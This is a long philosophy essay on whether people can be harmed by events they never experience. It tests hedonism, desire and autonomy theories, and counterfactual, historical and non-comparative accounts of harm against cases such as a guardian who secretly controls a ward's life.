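Kraut's and van der Deijl's views, like hedonism, imply that Ben's life is no worse than Alan's. Clara's case is different because Kraut includes choosing, planning, hoping and overcoming difficulties among the experiences that make human life rich. Ben has had plenty of these, since he has spent decades making decisions he believed in, whereas Clara has had very few. A pluralist can therefore say that the guardian harmed Clara by narrowing her experience, even if her life was as pleasant as any other. This gives experientialists an answer about Clara that Feinberg struggled to find. But it also has the odd implication that the guardian harmed Clara, who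 wouldn't mind his arrangements, and not Ben, whose orders he has been countermanding.

Kraut leaves aside the problem of false friends, but he offers a fallback position. Perhaps some goods lie outside experience, but no amount of them could be worth more than a sufficient amount of good experience. In that case, he says, experientialism would be so close to the truth that its falsity would make little practical difference. It would still make a difference to Ben, because when two lives are equal in experience, even a minor good outside experience makes one of them better. The fallback position would help the guardian only if he had made Ben's days much richer than Ben could have made them himself.

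Some hedonists can't accept the experience requirement. Heathwood, for example, thinks that a feeling counts as a pleasure if the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. Bramble points out that a feeling could then become a pleasure because the person's wants changed, even if it felt the same. He concludes that hedonists should instead say that pleasures are pleasant because of how they feel. The usual objection is that pleasures such as the warmth of a beach and the taste of cold beer don't feel at all alike. Bramble replies that we are bad at observing our own experience, so they might have something in common that we find hard to detect.

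### Arguments for the requirement

Many people, including Bramble, feel that an event that never makes a difference to someone's experience doesn't affect her in the way a harm must. Shelly Kagan once defended a more general principle that might explain this feeling. He suggested that a benefit to a person must involve that person's intrinsic properties, meaning what he is like in himself rather than how he relates to other things. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby on another continent, but he himself doesn't change. Likewise, nothing changes in Ben when the guardian takes his letter out of the postbox.

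Kagan found this principle overwhelmingly plausible but admitted he had no argument for it. Feinberg would surely reject it, because a stake in something outside oneself depends on how that thing turns out. The principle also doesn't by itself establish the experience requirement. A tumour the patient never feels still changes his body, so to exclude it as a harm we would need a further reason to think that only changes in the mind can matter.

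Bramble offers an argument for people who don't share his feeling:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after her death.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

Feinberg could accept the first premise, since he thinks it makes no difference to the contented founder whether his institution collapses a month before his death or soon after. But he rejects the second premise.

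Bramble supports the second premise with the lives of artists such as Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and Nick Drake, who suffered from loneliness or illness and despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work. All of them became enormously famous after they died, as they would dearly have wished. Bramble argues that if success could benefit the dead, we would have to say that their lives weren't so unfortunate after all. But we don't say this, and their lives seem tragic partly because success came too late.

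These examples show less than Bramble needs. On his own definition, something benefits a person if it makes her life better in some respect, and a life can improve in one respect and still be very unfortunate. We could compare van Gogh's life with that of a second van Gogh, whose landlord burned all his paintings in the week he died, instead of asking whether van Gogh's life was happy. Anyone who thinks the second man's life was even sadder accepts that later events make some difference. Bramble admits that posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he says he can't think of a principled reason why they would be. One possible reason, drawn from Kraut's fallback position, is that good and bad experiences matter far more than anything else.

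Bramble defends the first premise by asking why a person should have to be alive to receive a benefit that doesn't depend on her experience. He says it isn't enough to reply that the dead don't exist, because the person did exist once. Lin answers that an event can directly affect how well someone's life went only if it happens during that life. If Lin gives no reason for this principle, Bramble can ask his question again. But the principle is easy to justify for some goods. Lin observes that a person is an essential part of her own friendships, so they can't continue without her. The same is true of running a business or casting a vote. Someone can fail to have real friends, or real control over her shops, without realising it, but after her death there is no friendship or control left for anyone to take away. Fame and the success of a project, however, can continue for centuries without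 the person.

So someone who thinks control over one's own affairs is good in itself can agree with Bramble that nothing harms the dead and still hold that the guardian harmed Ben.

Van der Deijl has argued for the requirement in another way, which Lin worked out independently before deciding that it fails. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Only sentient beings, meaning those capable of having experiences, have any well-being.
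2. The experience requirement explains this well, because nothing can change the experiences of a being that has none.
3. Theories that reject the requirement can't plausibly explain it.
4. So we have good reason to accept the requirement.

The first premise is popular even among people who reject the requirement. Peter Singer, who is now a hedonist, believed for many years both that only sentient beings have well-being and that well-being consists in getting what one wants. To answer the third premise, people who hold both views must explain why an unfelt success can benefit a man who will never hear of it but not something that never feels anything.

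Lin replies that the right kind of theory can answer this. A desire theorist might say that the desires relevant to well-being are those in which the prospect of something attracts or excites us. If only beings with experiences can have such desires, then only they can be well or badly off. But once someone has such a desire, events can fulfil or frustrate it without her knowledge. Sentience would be necessary for well-being, but some changes in it could go unfelt.

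This reply works best for desire theories. Someone who thinks health is good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it, has to explain why an oak tree doesn't benefit from being healthy. She could say that health benefits only beings that can feel, but without a further reason this looks like an exception made to save the theory. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself has less to explain, since trees can't form friendships.

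Lin tentatively concludes that nobody can make a compelling case for the experience requirement. That doesn't refute it, and a person who finds the requirement obvious may not think it needs an argument. To change her mind, an opponent has to produce counterexamples that she finds more obvious than the requirement.

### The deceived businessman

The usual cases are pairs of lives that feel the same. In Kagan's, a businessman dies rightly believing that his wife and children loved him, that his town respected him, and that his firm was a success. A second businessman dies with the same beliefs after a life that felt the same, but all of them were false. In Petersen's version (2008, *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*), the second man's wife was unfaithful, his children were nice only when they wanted to borrow the car, and the townspeople were after his donations. His partner had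 been embezzling, and the firm would soon go bankrupt.

Hawkins prefers a pair of lives that she adapts from Roger Crisp. Molly has an excellent life and dies at a hundred. Neuropsychologists take her twin sister Polly at birth and connect her to an experience machine, which gives her exactly the same experiences for a hundred years. As in the two lives that Lin compares, nobody has to choose anything, and Polly has no earlier life whose loss we might regret on her behalf. If Molly's life was still better for her than Polly's was for Polly, the experience requirement is false.

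Defenders of the requirement usually accept that most people think the undeceived life is better, and try to explain this in some other way.

One suggestion is that people can't really imagine that the deception will never come out. Petersen, drawing on Fred Feldman, points out that if everyone around us were pretending, we would normally find out, because people aren't such good actors, and we would then be miserable. When we try to picture the businessman's life, we may picture some of that misery too. Petersen adds that the story leaves out whether the businessman would have wanted to know. If he had preferred not to put his pleasant life at risk, fewer people might say that it had gone badly.

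The same suggestion comes up in a dispute about compassion. Tobias Fuchs compares two women, called Jess and Ingrid in Fanciullo's *Do Fitting Emotions Tell Us Anything About Well-Being?* Both believe they are in loving marriages and their lives feel the same, but Ingrid's husband is cheating on her. Fuchs argues that an emotion is fitting only if its object has the feature that the emotion attributes to it. Fear, for example, is fitting toward a dangerous tiger but not toward a harmless spider. Compassion is fitting only if the person is badly off in some way. Fuchs holds that compassion for Ingrid is fitting because her husband deceives her, and concludes that the deception must make her worse off.

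Fanciullo replies that compassion for Ingrid only *seems* fitting. If I am frightened of a dog that looks aggressive, I have to find out whether it is dangerous before I can tell whether my fear is fitting. In the same way, we can't tell whether compassion for Ingrid is fitting until we know whether she is badly off, which is what we were supposed to learn from the test. This is a good objection to using compassion as a test, but it doesn't affect the original judgement about Ingrid.

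To explain that judgement, Fanciullo suggests that we feel sorry for Ingrid because she is so likely to be unhappy later. He changes the story so that both marriages are unhappy and either wife would be relieved to learn of an affair. Ingrid's husband still deceives her just as much, but compassion for her for being deceived seems much less fitting. Fanciullo concludes that the likely unhappiness was affecting our reaction to the original story.

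But the new story changes more than the wife's likely unhappiness. If she would be relieved by her husband's affair, she presumably no longer cares much whether he is faithful, so Feinberg would also say that the affair harms her less. To separate the two explanations, we would have to keep the marriage happy and remove the risk of discovery. Suppose Ingrid died last year without finding out, and her brother has just come across the husband's letters. Nothing unpleasant can happen to her now. If her brother still feels sorry for *her*, and isn't only angry with her husband, the risk of discovery can't be the reason. An experientialist could answer that he feels this way out of habit, carried over from ordinary cases, but hedonists gave the same explanation for the betrayed man's distress.

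Kagan himself instead distinguished how well off a person is from how good his life is, and suggested that deception might spoil the businessman's life without making the businessman worse off. A biographer would have to describe the marriage and the career as failures, whatever the man felt about them. This view is appealing in Ben's case, because his life story is largely about what someone else did. But it is hard to explain what it means for a life to go badly if it doesn't go badly *for* anyone. It could mean that the life contained little achievement or makes a sad story, and a hedonist can accept both. Yet people who pity the businessman often think that he himself missed something, not just that his life makes a worse story.

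We may also be reacting to the bad behaviour of the wife, the children and the embezzler. We can control for this by looking at cases without a culprit, such as McMahan's man on the island and the printing error that attaches a politician's name to a swindler's photograph. The judgement seems weaker in these cases, but it doesn't disappear.

### Weijers's two objections

In the conference talk *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, Weijers (2017) argued that the example is too badly designed to count as evidence. His first complaint is the freebie problem, which also affects Lin's pair of lives. The undeceived businessman gets everything the deceived one gets, and the truth as well. Weijers shows that the same design would work against hedonism's opponents. Someone who believes that only truth, beauty and friendship are good for people might have to choose between two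 lives that contain equal amounts of all three, one very happy and the other very sad. She would be foolish not to choose the happy one, but her choice wouldn't refute her theory.

The second complaint is that the story is implausible, because so much deception could hardly go unnoticed, and even if it did, it would affect the man's experience. Weijers remarks that the hugs would lack some tenderness. Readers are told that the two lives feel the same, but they may be unable to believe it.

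Weijers's alternative story is about Jenny and Fred, a married couple who love discussing the arguments against religion. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the conversations because Jenny enjoys them so much. His religion also makes him a more attentive husband. Jenny never suspects anything before they die together in a balloon accident. Weijers asks us to compare her with a second Jenny, whose husband took up an online game instead. The second Jenny was never deceived, but her life and marriage were less happy. In this story, avoiding the deception means giving up some happiness, and the deceiver is kind.

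Someone who prefers the first Jenny's life doesn't have to be a hedonist, though. She may think the deception was bad for Jenny but that a better marriage more than made up for it. The story can show that deception matters little compared with happiness without showing that it doesn't matter at all.

Neither complaint does much to weaken Nagel's argument about the betrayed man. Nagel doesn't ask anyone to choose between two lives, so he isn't offering a freebie. He observes that people are reasonably upset when they discover a betrayal, and asks what would explain this. The complaint about plausibility has more force, especially against Fischer's version, in which a whole circle of friends and relatives has to keep up the pretence. But Feinberg's libel case requires no pretence, because everyone who despises the victim lives far away, and McMahan's example only requires that the bad news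 not reach the island for a weekend.

The guardian example is much more vulnerable to this objection. Ben's friends have been replying for decades to letters he didn't write, and it is hard to believe that nobody ever mentioned something that puzzled him. The example would be more plausible if the guardian had only swapped a single ballot, but then Ben would have lost very little on any theory, and our judgements about small losses are less firm. It is harder to believe that a larger loss would leave no trace in his experience.

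### Happiness that must be informed and autonomous

Wayne Sumner tries to keep what is attractive about the experience requirement without having to call the deceived businessman well off. He thinks well-being consists of authentic happiness. To be happy, in his sense, a person must feel good and judge that her life is going well. To be authentic, her happiness must also be informed, so that she endorses her life as it really is, and autonomous, so that she judges it by her own values.

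Sumner says this theory has an experience requirement, because nobody can have well-being without being happy. But Hawkins points out that it doesn't satisfy the requirement in the more common sense, since facts a person is unaware of can make her worse off than she thinks. On Hawkins's reading, they can't make her better off than she thinks.

Sumner counts a person as informed if further information about the parts of her life that matter to her wouldn't change how she assesses it. So whether the guardian has harmed Ben depends on how Ben would judge his life if he knew. If he would say that it had been a farce, his happiness about the shops and the letters wasn't authentic, and he was worse off than Alan. If he would laugh and say that he had a wonderful time anyway, the guardian did him no harm of this kind. The fury he would have felt on finding out shows only that he was endorsing a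 life he didn't have.

Petersen thinks this makes well-being unstable. Suppose someone looks back on a period of deception and decides that his life was going badly then. Ten years later he knows no more about it, but his values have changed, and he decides that his life was going well. Both assessments are informed, and Sumner doesn't say which one counts. The problem is worse for Ben, who never makes either assessment. He might have been furious if someone had told him at forty and amused if someone had told him at eighty, and the theory gives us no basis for choosing between these reactions.

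Another of Petersen's objections concerns bad experiences. A man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, but you didn't know that, and you have just been through one of the worst moments of your life. Petersen argues that on Sumner's theory we can't say you were badly off at that moment, because false beliefs caused your misery. That would be absurd, but it follows only if misery, like happiness, has to be informed. If Hawkins is right that nobody can be better off than she thinks, you were as badly off as you felt. Sumner would then have to explain why false beliefs can cancel the value of a good experience but not the harm of a bad one.

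In Petersen's last case, you visit a hospital and have time to see only one of two dying acquaintances. You don't like the first man and would visit him to ease your conscience, but he would believe you were fond of him and would be very happy. The second man knows what you think of him and would be slightly pleased to see you. Sumner also holds that well-being is all that matters morally. Together, his views imply that only the second man's slight pleasure gives you a reason to visit, since the first man's happiness wouldn't be authentic. Petersen concedes that the fault may lie in Sumner's moral view rather than in his theory of well-being. Sumner could also count inauthentic happiness for something, but less than authentic happiness, though he would then have to give up the claim that information is necessary for well-being. This would let him say, more believably, that decades of enjoyment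 did Ben some good, though less than they did Alan.

Sumner's second condition, autonomy, is relevant to Clara's case. She wouldn't judge her life differently if someone explained the guardian's arrangements to her, so her happiness seems informed. But Sumner doubts that we should take a hopeless beggar's or a dominated housewife's report of satisfaction at face value. Such people may never have had the chance to form their own values, and the same could be true of Clara. On this view, the guardian harmed her through her upbringing, even if she never wanted anything he denied her. This verdict depends on an account of autonomy that Sumner doesn't fully work out. All children get most of their first values from the people who raise them, so Sumner needs to say what the guardian did to Clara that ordinary parents don't.

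### Benefits that one has to know about

On another intermediate view, events in the world can be good or bad for a person in themselves, but only if she knows about them. Hawkins calls this the conditional value thesis, and describes it without defending it. Suppose the woman who campaigned for the footpath emigrates, and the council opens the path a year later. A desire theorist may say that her life has gone better, even if nobody tells her. According to the conditional value thesis, the open path does her no good until she hears about it.

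Hawkins thinks that someone who holds this view rejects experientialism but can keep the experience requirement, because anything that benefits or harms a person must still enter her experience. This is true of the requirement as Hawkins prefers to state it, but not of Lin's version. Two fathers could have the same experiences and be equally sure that their sons are happy, though one is wrong because his son hides his misery. Only the father who is right can *know* that his son is happy, so only he has the benefit. The mistaken father resembles Bramble's singer, who lost her fame without hearing about it.

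The view therefore allows for some unexperienced harms. Alan knows that he runs his own business, and this knowledge is good for him. Ben doesn't run his, so he can't know that he does, and he lacks this good. The guardian's interference isn't bad for Ben in itself, because he never learns of it, but Ben is still worse off than Alan.

On the conditional value thesis, the libel in Feinberg's example would harm its victim only if he already knew that people in the remote county thought well of him. He had no idea what they thought of him, so the lie took away no known good. Feinberg considered the libel a clearer case of harm than the secret affair, but on this thesis the affair is much clearer, since a husband or wife normally knows about and values a faithful marriage.

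One might also think that knowledge is good for people in its own right. Hawkins separates this from the idea that what matters is whether a person's desires come true. If Polly wants something, she may or may not get it, and she may or may not know whether she has. A pure desire theorist thinks that Polly is better off whenever she gets it, and that knowing makes no difference. Someone who values only knowledge thinks that she is better off whenever she knows, even if she didn't get what she wanted. As Hawkins says, many plausible theories will give some weight to both.

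Alan has what he wants and knows it, while Ben lacks what he wants and doesn't know it, so a desire theorist and someone who values only knowledge would both say that Alan is better off. They disagree about what would help Ben. If someone told Ben everything, the desire theorist would say that this alone did nothing to repair the harm, because the guardian would still be running the shops. The person who values only knowledge would say that Ben was now as well off as Alan in the respect that mattered. She would also have to say that a guardian who took over Ben's affairs openly and kept him informed had done him no harm of this kind.

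## Harmed compared with what

Most of the verdicts on Ben so far come from comparing him with Alan, whose life feels the same. But the guardian can't have harmed Ben just by leaving him worse off than Alan. If the guardian harmed Ben, then Ben must be worse off than he was before, worse off than he would otherwise have been, or simply badly off. Philosophers have defended accounts of harm based on each of these conditions. Two people who agree about what makes a life go well can still disagree about whether the guardian harmed Ben if they hold different accounts of harm.

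### Worse off than he would have been

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if he would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this in terms of possible worlds. An event is harmful overall for someone if he is worse off as a result of it than he is in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. The closest world is, roughly, the one most like ours apart from the missing event. The size of the harm is the person's well-being without the event minus his well-being with it.

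Feinberg came to hold a version of this account. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry 2003) discusses Feinberg's example of a model who is wrongfully detained and misses the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thinks the detention leaves her no worse off than she was before, but still harms her because she would have been much richer without it.

In a variant of the case, a second guardian would have taken over Ben's letters, vote and shops on the same day and in the same way if the first hadn't. Ben would have been no better off without the first guardian, so on the counterfactual account the first guardian didn't harm him. The second guardian didn't harm Ben either, because he never did anything.

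Philosophers call this the preemption problem. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, considers it fatal to the counterfactual account. In his example, Jim breaks a man's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The account implies that the break doesn't harm the man, which seems absurd. If we also define benefits counterfactually, the break benefits him.

Feinberg tried to answer a similar objection. A careless taxi driver breaks a passenger's leg, and the passenger misses a plane that crashes and kills everyone on board. Feinberg says the driver harmed the passenger because, until the crash, the passenger was worse off than he would have been without the injury. Perry replies with a case that has no such interval. One fire burns down a house and uses up fuel that a second fire would have needed to reach it. Without the first fire, the second would have reached the house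 at exactly the same moment and burned it down. The owner was never worse off than he would otherwise have been, but the first fire obviously harmed him.

Perhaps we should compare Ben's life with one in which the guardian left him alone, which the guardian could have done even though it isn't what would have happened. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, revises the counterfactual account to give priority to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends another version of the account as a solution. Any such repair has to limit which alternatives count, because the guardian could also have given Ben his own fortune. If that alternative counted, the guardian would harm Ben every day that he kept it.

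Judith Thomson's solution, as Rabenberg explains it, is that one person harms another by putting him in a state that is in some way worse than another state this prevents him from being in. The first guardian stopped Ben from running his own business, so he harmed Ben whatever the second guardian would have done. Rabenberg objects with the case of a dying patient who can't move her little finger and could take one of two pills. One would save her life and let her move the finger painlessly, but leave her paraplegic. The other would cure her completely, except that moving the finger would always hurt slightly. A friend gives her the second pill, as she asks. On Thomson's view he has harmed her, because he has prevented her from having a painless finger.

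The counterfactual account can also count too many things as harms. *Doing Harm* discusses an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin would have had the clubs if Batman hadn't decided to keep them, so the account implies that the decision harmed Robin. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. A critic of the guardian has to be careful about this distinction, since a guardian who could have made someone's life even better hasn't obviously harmed him by not doing so.

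### Worse off than he was before

Perry thinks the preemption cases show that we should compare a person's situation with his own past. On his historical account, something harms a person only if it causes one of his relevant interests to get worse over time. He offers this as a necessary condition, not a full definition, because he thinks some setbacks are not harms. *What it means for an event to harm* also defends a historical baseline, as part of the view that an event harms someone by causing him to be worse off.

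The second guardian no longer matters, because Ben was running his shops on Monday and the first guardian was running them on Tuesday. What someone else would have done on Tuesday may affect how much compensation the guardian owes Ben, but not whether the guardian harmed him. Perry finds a similar division in the law. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, two fires joined and destroyed a house that either would have destroyed alone. The court said the defendant, who had set one fire, wouldn't have to pay if the other had natural causes, but would have to pay in full if someone had set it wrongfully. By the same reasoning, the guardian couldn't escape liability by pointing out that someone else was waiting to interfere.

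Perry also disagrees with Feinberg about the detained model. He says she *is* worse off than before, because she has lost the option of entering the pageant. Losing a valuable option sets back her autonomy and is already a harm, and the million dollars she fails to win is a further consequence. This fits Ben well, because he lost the option of deciding what to write to his friends as soon as the guardian started opening his letters. Perry's argument doesn't require that Ben felt the loss.

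It fits Clara less well, because the guardian has arranged her life from the beginning and she never had any control to lose. Perry faces the same difficulty with a child who is born with one arm because someone did something to his mother's body before she conceived. The child hasn't lost an arm, but someone seems to have harmed him. Perry tentatively suggests that a fetus has a natural potential to develop two arms, and that interfering with this potential can count as making things worse. If so, Clara presumably had a natural potential to become an adult who makes her own decisions. But Perry admits that this suggestion is risky. Whenever someone would have been better off without an event, we could say that the event interfered with a potential, and the historical account would turn into the counterfactual one.

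Shiffrin's *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012) also challenges the historical account, which compares a person's situation with her earlier one. Harry is about to help a woman in trouble, and you stop him. She is no worse off than she was a moment ago. A defender of the historical account might say that she was about to get help and now she isn't. Shiffrin replies that Harry may still be about to help, with you blocking every attempt, so her position hasn't changed. And if losing the prospect of help makes her worse off, then we are really comparing her situation with what would have happened without you.

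### Simply badly off

Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman both defend non-comparative accounts, on which a harm is a bad condition, regardless of what came before it or what would have happened otherwise. Shiffrin reports that Harman counts a state as harmful if it is in some respect worse than life in a healthy body, such as pain, disease, deformity or early death. Shiffrin objects that many harms don't affect our health. In her own account, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will or is deeply foreign to it. In an earlier article that Perry quotes, she says that harms typically obstruct a person's efforts to shape a life that is authentically her own.

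Preemption is no problem for either account, since a broken arm is bad to have whatever Joe was planning. The accounts differ about Ben, who is in good health, so nothing on Harman's list applies to him. But the guardian has spent decades obstructing his efforts to shape his own life, which is close to Shiffrin's description of a typical harm. Ben doesn't know this, so one might doubt that it clashes with his will. Rabenberg considers a similar doubt about someone whose arm is broken while he is unconscious, and suggests that Shiffrin could appeal to what the person would object to if he were in a position to.

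Clara wouldn't object to anything. Rabenberg's counterexample to Shiffrin is a man so depressed that he has no wishes at all, not even hidden ones. Breaking his arm still harms him, though it can't conflict with his will. Shiffrin might answer that Clara couldn't *rationally* will the guardian's arrangements, but Shiffrin would then have to explain why accepting a comfortable life is irrational.

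Rabenberg also argues that people can suffer a harm without ending up badly off. A brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence harms her, although there is nothing bad about average intelligence. People can also end up badly off without anyone having harmed them. Suppose a man has lost his right arm, and an incompetent magician gives him a new one that hurts when he raises it and often falls asleep. The magician has caused him to have a bad arm, but it would be strange to say that the magician harmed him.

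Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two approaches, so that a person suffers a harm if he is either worse off or badly off. This covers both the genius and someone with a painful condition from birth. It also implies that the man with the new arm is suffering a harm, so Unruh has to distinguish suffering a harm from being harmed by the magician.

### A ward with three possible lives

A numerical example helps separate the choice of baseline from the dispute about feelings. Suppose a guardian secretly takes control of the life of an eighteen-year-old ward, David. If we score David's life by how good it feels to him, it scores 70 under the guardian's control. It would have scored 90 if the guardian had taught him to manage his affairs and then left him alone, and 20 if he had had no guardian and had never learned to manage them.

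A hedonist who compares David's life with self-rule has to say that the guardian harmed him, because 90 − 70 = 20. David doesn't notice this harm, since he has never lived the life that would have felt worth 90 and has no reason to think he is missing it. The harm is unnoticed but not unexperienced, so hedonists don't have to approve of every guardian who keeps his ward content. A second hedonist could agree with the first about the value of every feeling David has ever had, but compare his life with one in which he has neither a guardian nor any competence. The result is then 20 − 70 = −50, which is a benefit of 50.

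If David's life already felt worth 70 before the guardian took over, a hedonist who uses a historical baseline finds no harm, because David's life feels no different from before. A non-comparativist who counts a life below 50 as badly off also finds no harm, though she would if David were living at 20.

Now suppose the guardian becomes so skilful that David's life feels exactly as it would have felt if he had run it himself. Both lives feel worth 90, so a hedonist, or anyone else who accepts the experience requirement, subtracts one from the other and gets 0. Someone who thinks that control over one's own life is good in itself still finds a difference between the two lives. Suppose she counts that control as worth 15 whenever David makes his own decisions, including bad ones.

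| David's life under the guardian, compared with | How the two lives feel | Counting feelings only | Counting control as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rule | 70 and 90 | harm of 20 | harm of 35 |
| No guardian and no competence | 70 and 20 | benefit of 50 | benefit of 35 |
| Self-rule, with a skilful guardian | 90 and 90 | no harm | harm of 15 |

Only the last row isolates the dispute about unexperienced harm. Both sides use the same baseline and agree about how the lives feel, so they disagree only about the 15. People who reject the experience requirement can also disagree with each other about that number. A list theorist who includes autonomy will always make it positive, while a desire theorist may set it at 0 if David is like Clara.

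How much someone values control also determines how much better David's life would have to feel to make up for losing it. If the guardian could raise how good his life feels to 100, compared with 90 under self-rule, the hedonist would count that as a benefit of 10. Someone who values control at 15 would count it as a harm of 5, while someone who values control at 5 would count it as a benefit of 5. A person can therefore reject hedonism and still think that a good enough guardian leaves his ward better off.

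### Who chooses the baseline

The guardian will prefer to compare David's life with the one that would have felt worth 20, while David's friends will prefer the one worth 90. On the counterfactual account, the right comparison depends on which event we are judging and what would have happened without it, not on what either side prefers.

Both comparisons can be correct. Suppose David would have learned to manage at eighteen if the guardian had stayed away. By fifty, he has never made a decision that took effect, and he would be helpless if the guardian stopped. From then on, David is better off each year the guardian continues than he would be without him. But the guardian still harmed David by taking over when he was eighteen. Similarly, if a man breaks his neighbour's leg and then lends him crutches, the neighbour is better off with the crutches, but lending them doesn't excuse breaking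 the leg.

It is much harder to know what David would have done at eighteen. He might have managed well or lost everything by twenty-five. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals there is no definite answer, even an unknown one, to how good or bad any event was for someone. It could be anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the counterfactual account can avoid this only if we may ignore untypical ways things might have gone. We then have to decide which possibilities are typical for David, but we lack the obvious evidence because the guardian never let him try.

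We might instead set the baseline at how well off David would be if the guardian had done what he ought to have done. Feinberg takes a similar approach to a doctor who improves a patient's condition but negligently does less than she should have. He says she harms the patient, because the patient is worse off than if she had done her duty. Perry thinks she only fails to benefit the patient. If the guardian had a duty to teach David, Feinberg's approach makes 90 the right baseline. But we would have to know what the guardian owed David before we could say whether he harmed him, so we couldn't use the harm to explain the duty.

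Another suggestion is to compare the person's situation with what is normal. *Harm* (Cohen 2018) describes Sue, who is drowning while a man in a boat turns away from her. Whether he sets back her interests depends on the baseline. Some people use the statistical norm, by which she would be safely on land. That may seem reasonable for Sue, but it fails for David, as it did for Feldman's girl who never learned to read. If every eighteen-year-old in David's town had a guardian, his life at 70 would be normal, and by this standard nobody would have harmed him.

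### Better off overall, worse off in one respect

Even if the comparison with 20 is the right one, and David has benefited overall, the guardian may still have harmed him. Rabenberg imagines a drug that cures a paralysed left hand but paralyses the little finger of the right. The drug leaves the patient much better off, but it also harms him. Rabenberg therefore thinks that both the counterfactual and the historical accounts should define harm in terms of being worse off *in some respect*. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists serious objections to the counterfactual account, including that it makes it hard to see how we could harm someone while benefiting him. Rabenberg's wording avoids this objection.

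Feinberg thought that harms and benefits should be added up. If a rescuer has to break a man's arm to save his life, Feinberg says the rescuer caused a harmful condition but didn't harm the man on balance, and so didn't harm him in the relevant sense. Perry and Shiffrin think the rescuer did harm him but was justified. Perry's main reason is that people have many interests, such as health, privacy, dignity and autonomy, and he sees no grounds for thinking they all reduce to one. If he is right, the table's last column is misleading, because it adds feelings and control on one scale. We should say instead that the guardian improved how David's life feels and harmed his autonomy.

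This affects what the guardian has to justify. Shiffrin thinks that we may inflict a lesser harm on someone without his consent to save him from a greater one, but not just to give him a benefit. Breaking a healthy patient's arm is wrong even if the operation will also give her a great benefit. Shiffrin thinks the patient could reasonably demand compensation even if she is glad of the operation afterwards, whereas the rescued man could not.

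If David would otherwise have had a miserable life at 20, the guardian resembles the rescuer, at least if there was no less intrusive way to help. If David would have had a life at 90 and the guardian took control to raise it to 100, the guardian resembles the surgeon, and a benefit of 10, as a hedonist measures it, isn't enough to excuse him. This argument requires that losing control is itself a harm. A hedonist can agree that some benefits leave harms behind, such as the pain of the broken arm. But if David's life feels at least as good at every moment, she can't identify any such harm.

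### People who owe their existence to the arrangement

Suppose Clara's parents met only because the guardian had rearranged both their lives. If he had left them alone, Clara would never have been born, so she can't complain that she would have been better off without his arrangements. She also can't say that the arrangements made her worse off than before, because there was no earlier time when she was better off.

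The non-identity problem arises when a choice affects who comes into existence. According to Hanser's *Harming and Procreating*, Derek Parfit argued that a choice doesn't harm someone in a morally relevant sense if her life is worth living and she wouldn't have existed without the choice. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life* points out that the same parents would have a different child if they conceived at a different time, because different gametes would be involved. If guardians controlled where everybody lived and worked, they would constantly change when people conceived. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the guardians.

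In *Wrongful Life*, McMahan (2001) describes a negligent doctor who screens a couple and wrongly assures them that there is no risk of passing on a genetic defect that causes moderately severe cognitive impairment. Suppose they then have a child with the defect, and a correct result would have led them to have a different child. The doctor has clearly done something wrong, but he hasn't left this child worse off than she would otherwise have been.

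Clara has a better complaint about what the guardian did after she was conceived. Parfit also described a risky energy policy that exposes people to radiation long afterwards, when everyone alive owes their existence to the policy. Hanser argues that an account of harming can explain how the people who chose the policy harm those exposed. Considered separately from the policy, the radiation makes them ill, and if it had never escaped, the same people would have been healthy. Similarly, if the guardian had let Clara choose her own trade at eighteen, she would still have been Clara. He can't answer that complaint by saying that she owes him her life, any more than a parent can. How much he harmed her depends on what her life would have been like and on whether control matters apart from how it feels.

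Comparing a person with how they would otherwise have been doesn't work for a condition they couldn't have existed without. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* describes a man called Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful, untreatable condition. On a non-comparative account, the condition still harms him because it is bad for him. Suppose the guardian arranged for the birth of people who, like Nagel's mole, could never have developed the capacity to run their own lives. If their lives were pleasant, his later treatment of them need not have made them worse off. They could still have a complaint if their condition was bad in itself or if he had breached a duty to them.

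## Being wronged without being harmed

A complaint about a breach of duty doesn't need a baseline. If the guardian had a duty to Clara to let her choose her own trade, he wronged her by choosing it for her, even if nobody can say which other life to compare hers with. But this is only possible if someone can breach a duty to a person without making her life go worse.

Arthur Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that a familiar class of wrongs involves no harm. In his best-known example, he lets himself into your home while you are at the office, using burglary keys that don't damage the locks, and takes a nap in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, leaves everything clean, and is too light to wear out the mattress. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, adds that nobody ever learns of the visit and that it has no discernible effects. Most people who discuss the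 case think the visitor has wronged you. Edwards agrees, although he defends a version of the harm principle.

### Sovereignty over body and property

Ripstein bases his explanation on Mill's claim, made a few sentences after stating the harm principle, that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Ripstein thinks that anyone who takes this claim seriously should give up the harm principle. On his view, it is up to you who sleeps in your bed, and the visitor wronged you by deciding that himself. This would be true even if he had left the room tidier than he found it. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) notes that defenders of the harm principle often rely on personal sovereignty to explain how their principle applies. Critics can then reply that sovereignty is enough by itself and that harm is unnecessary.

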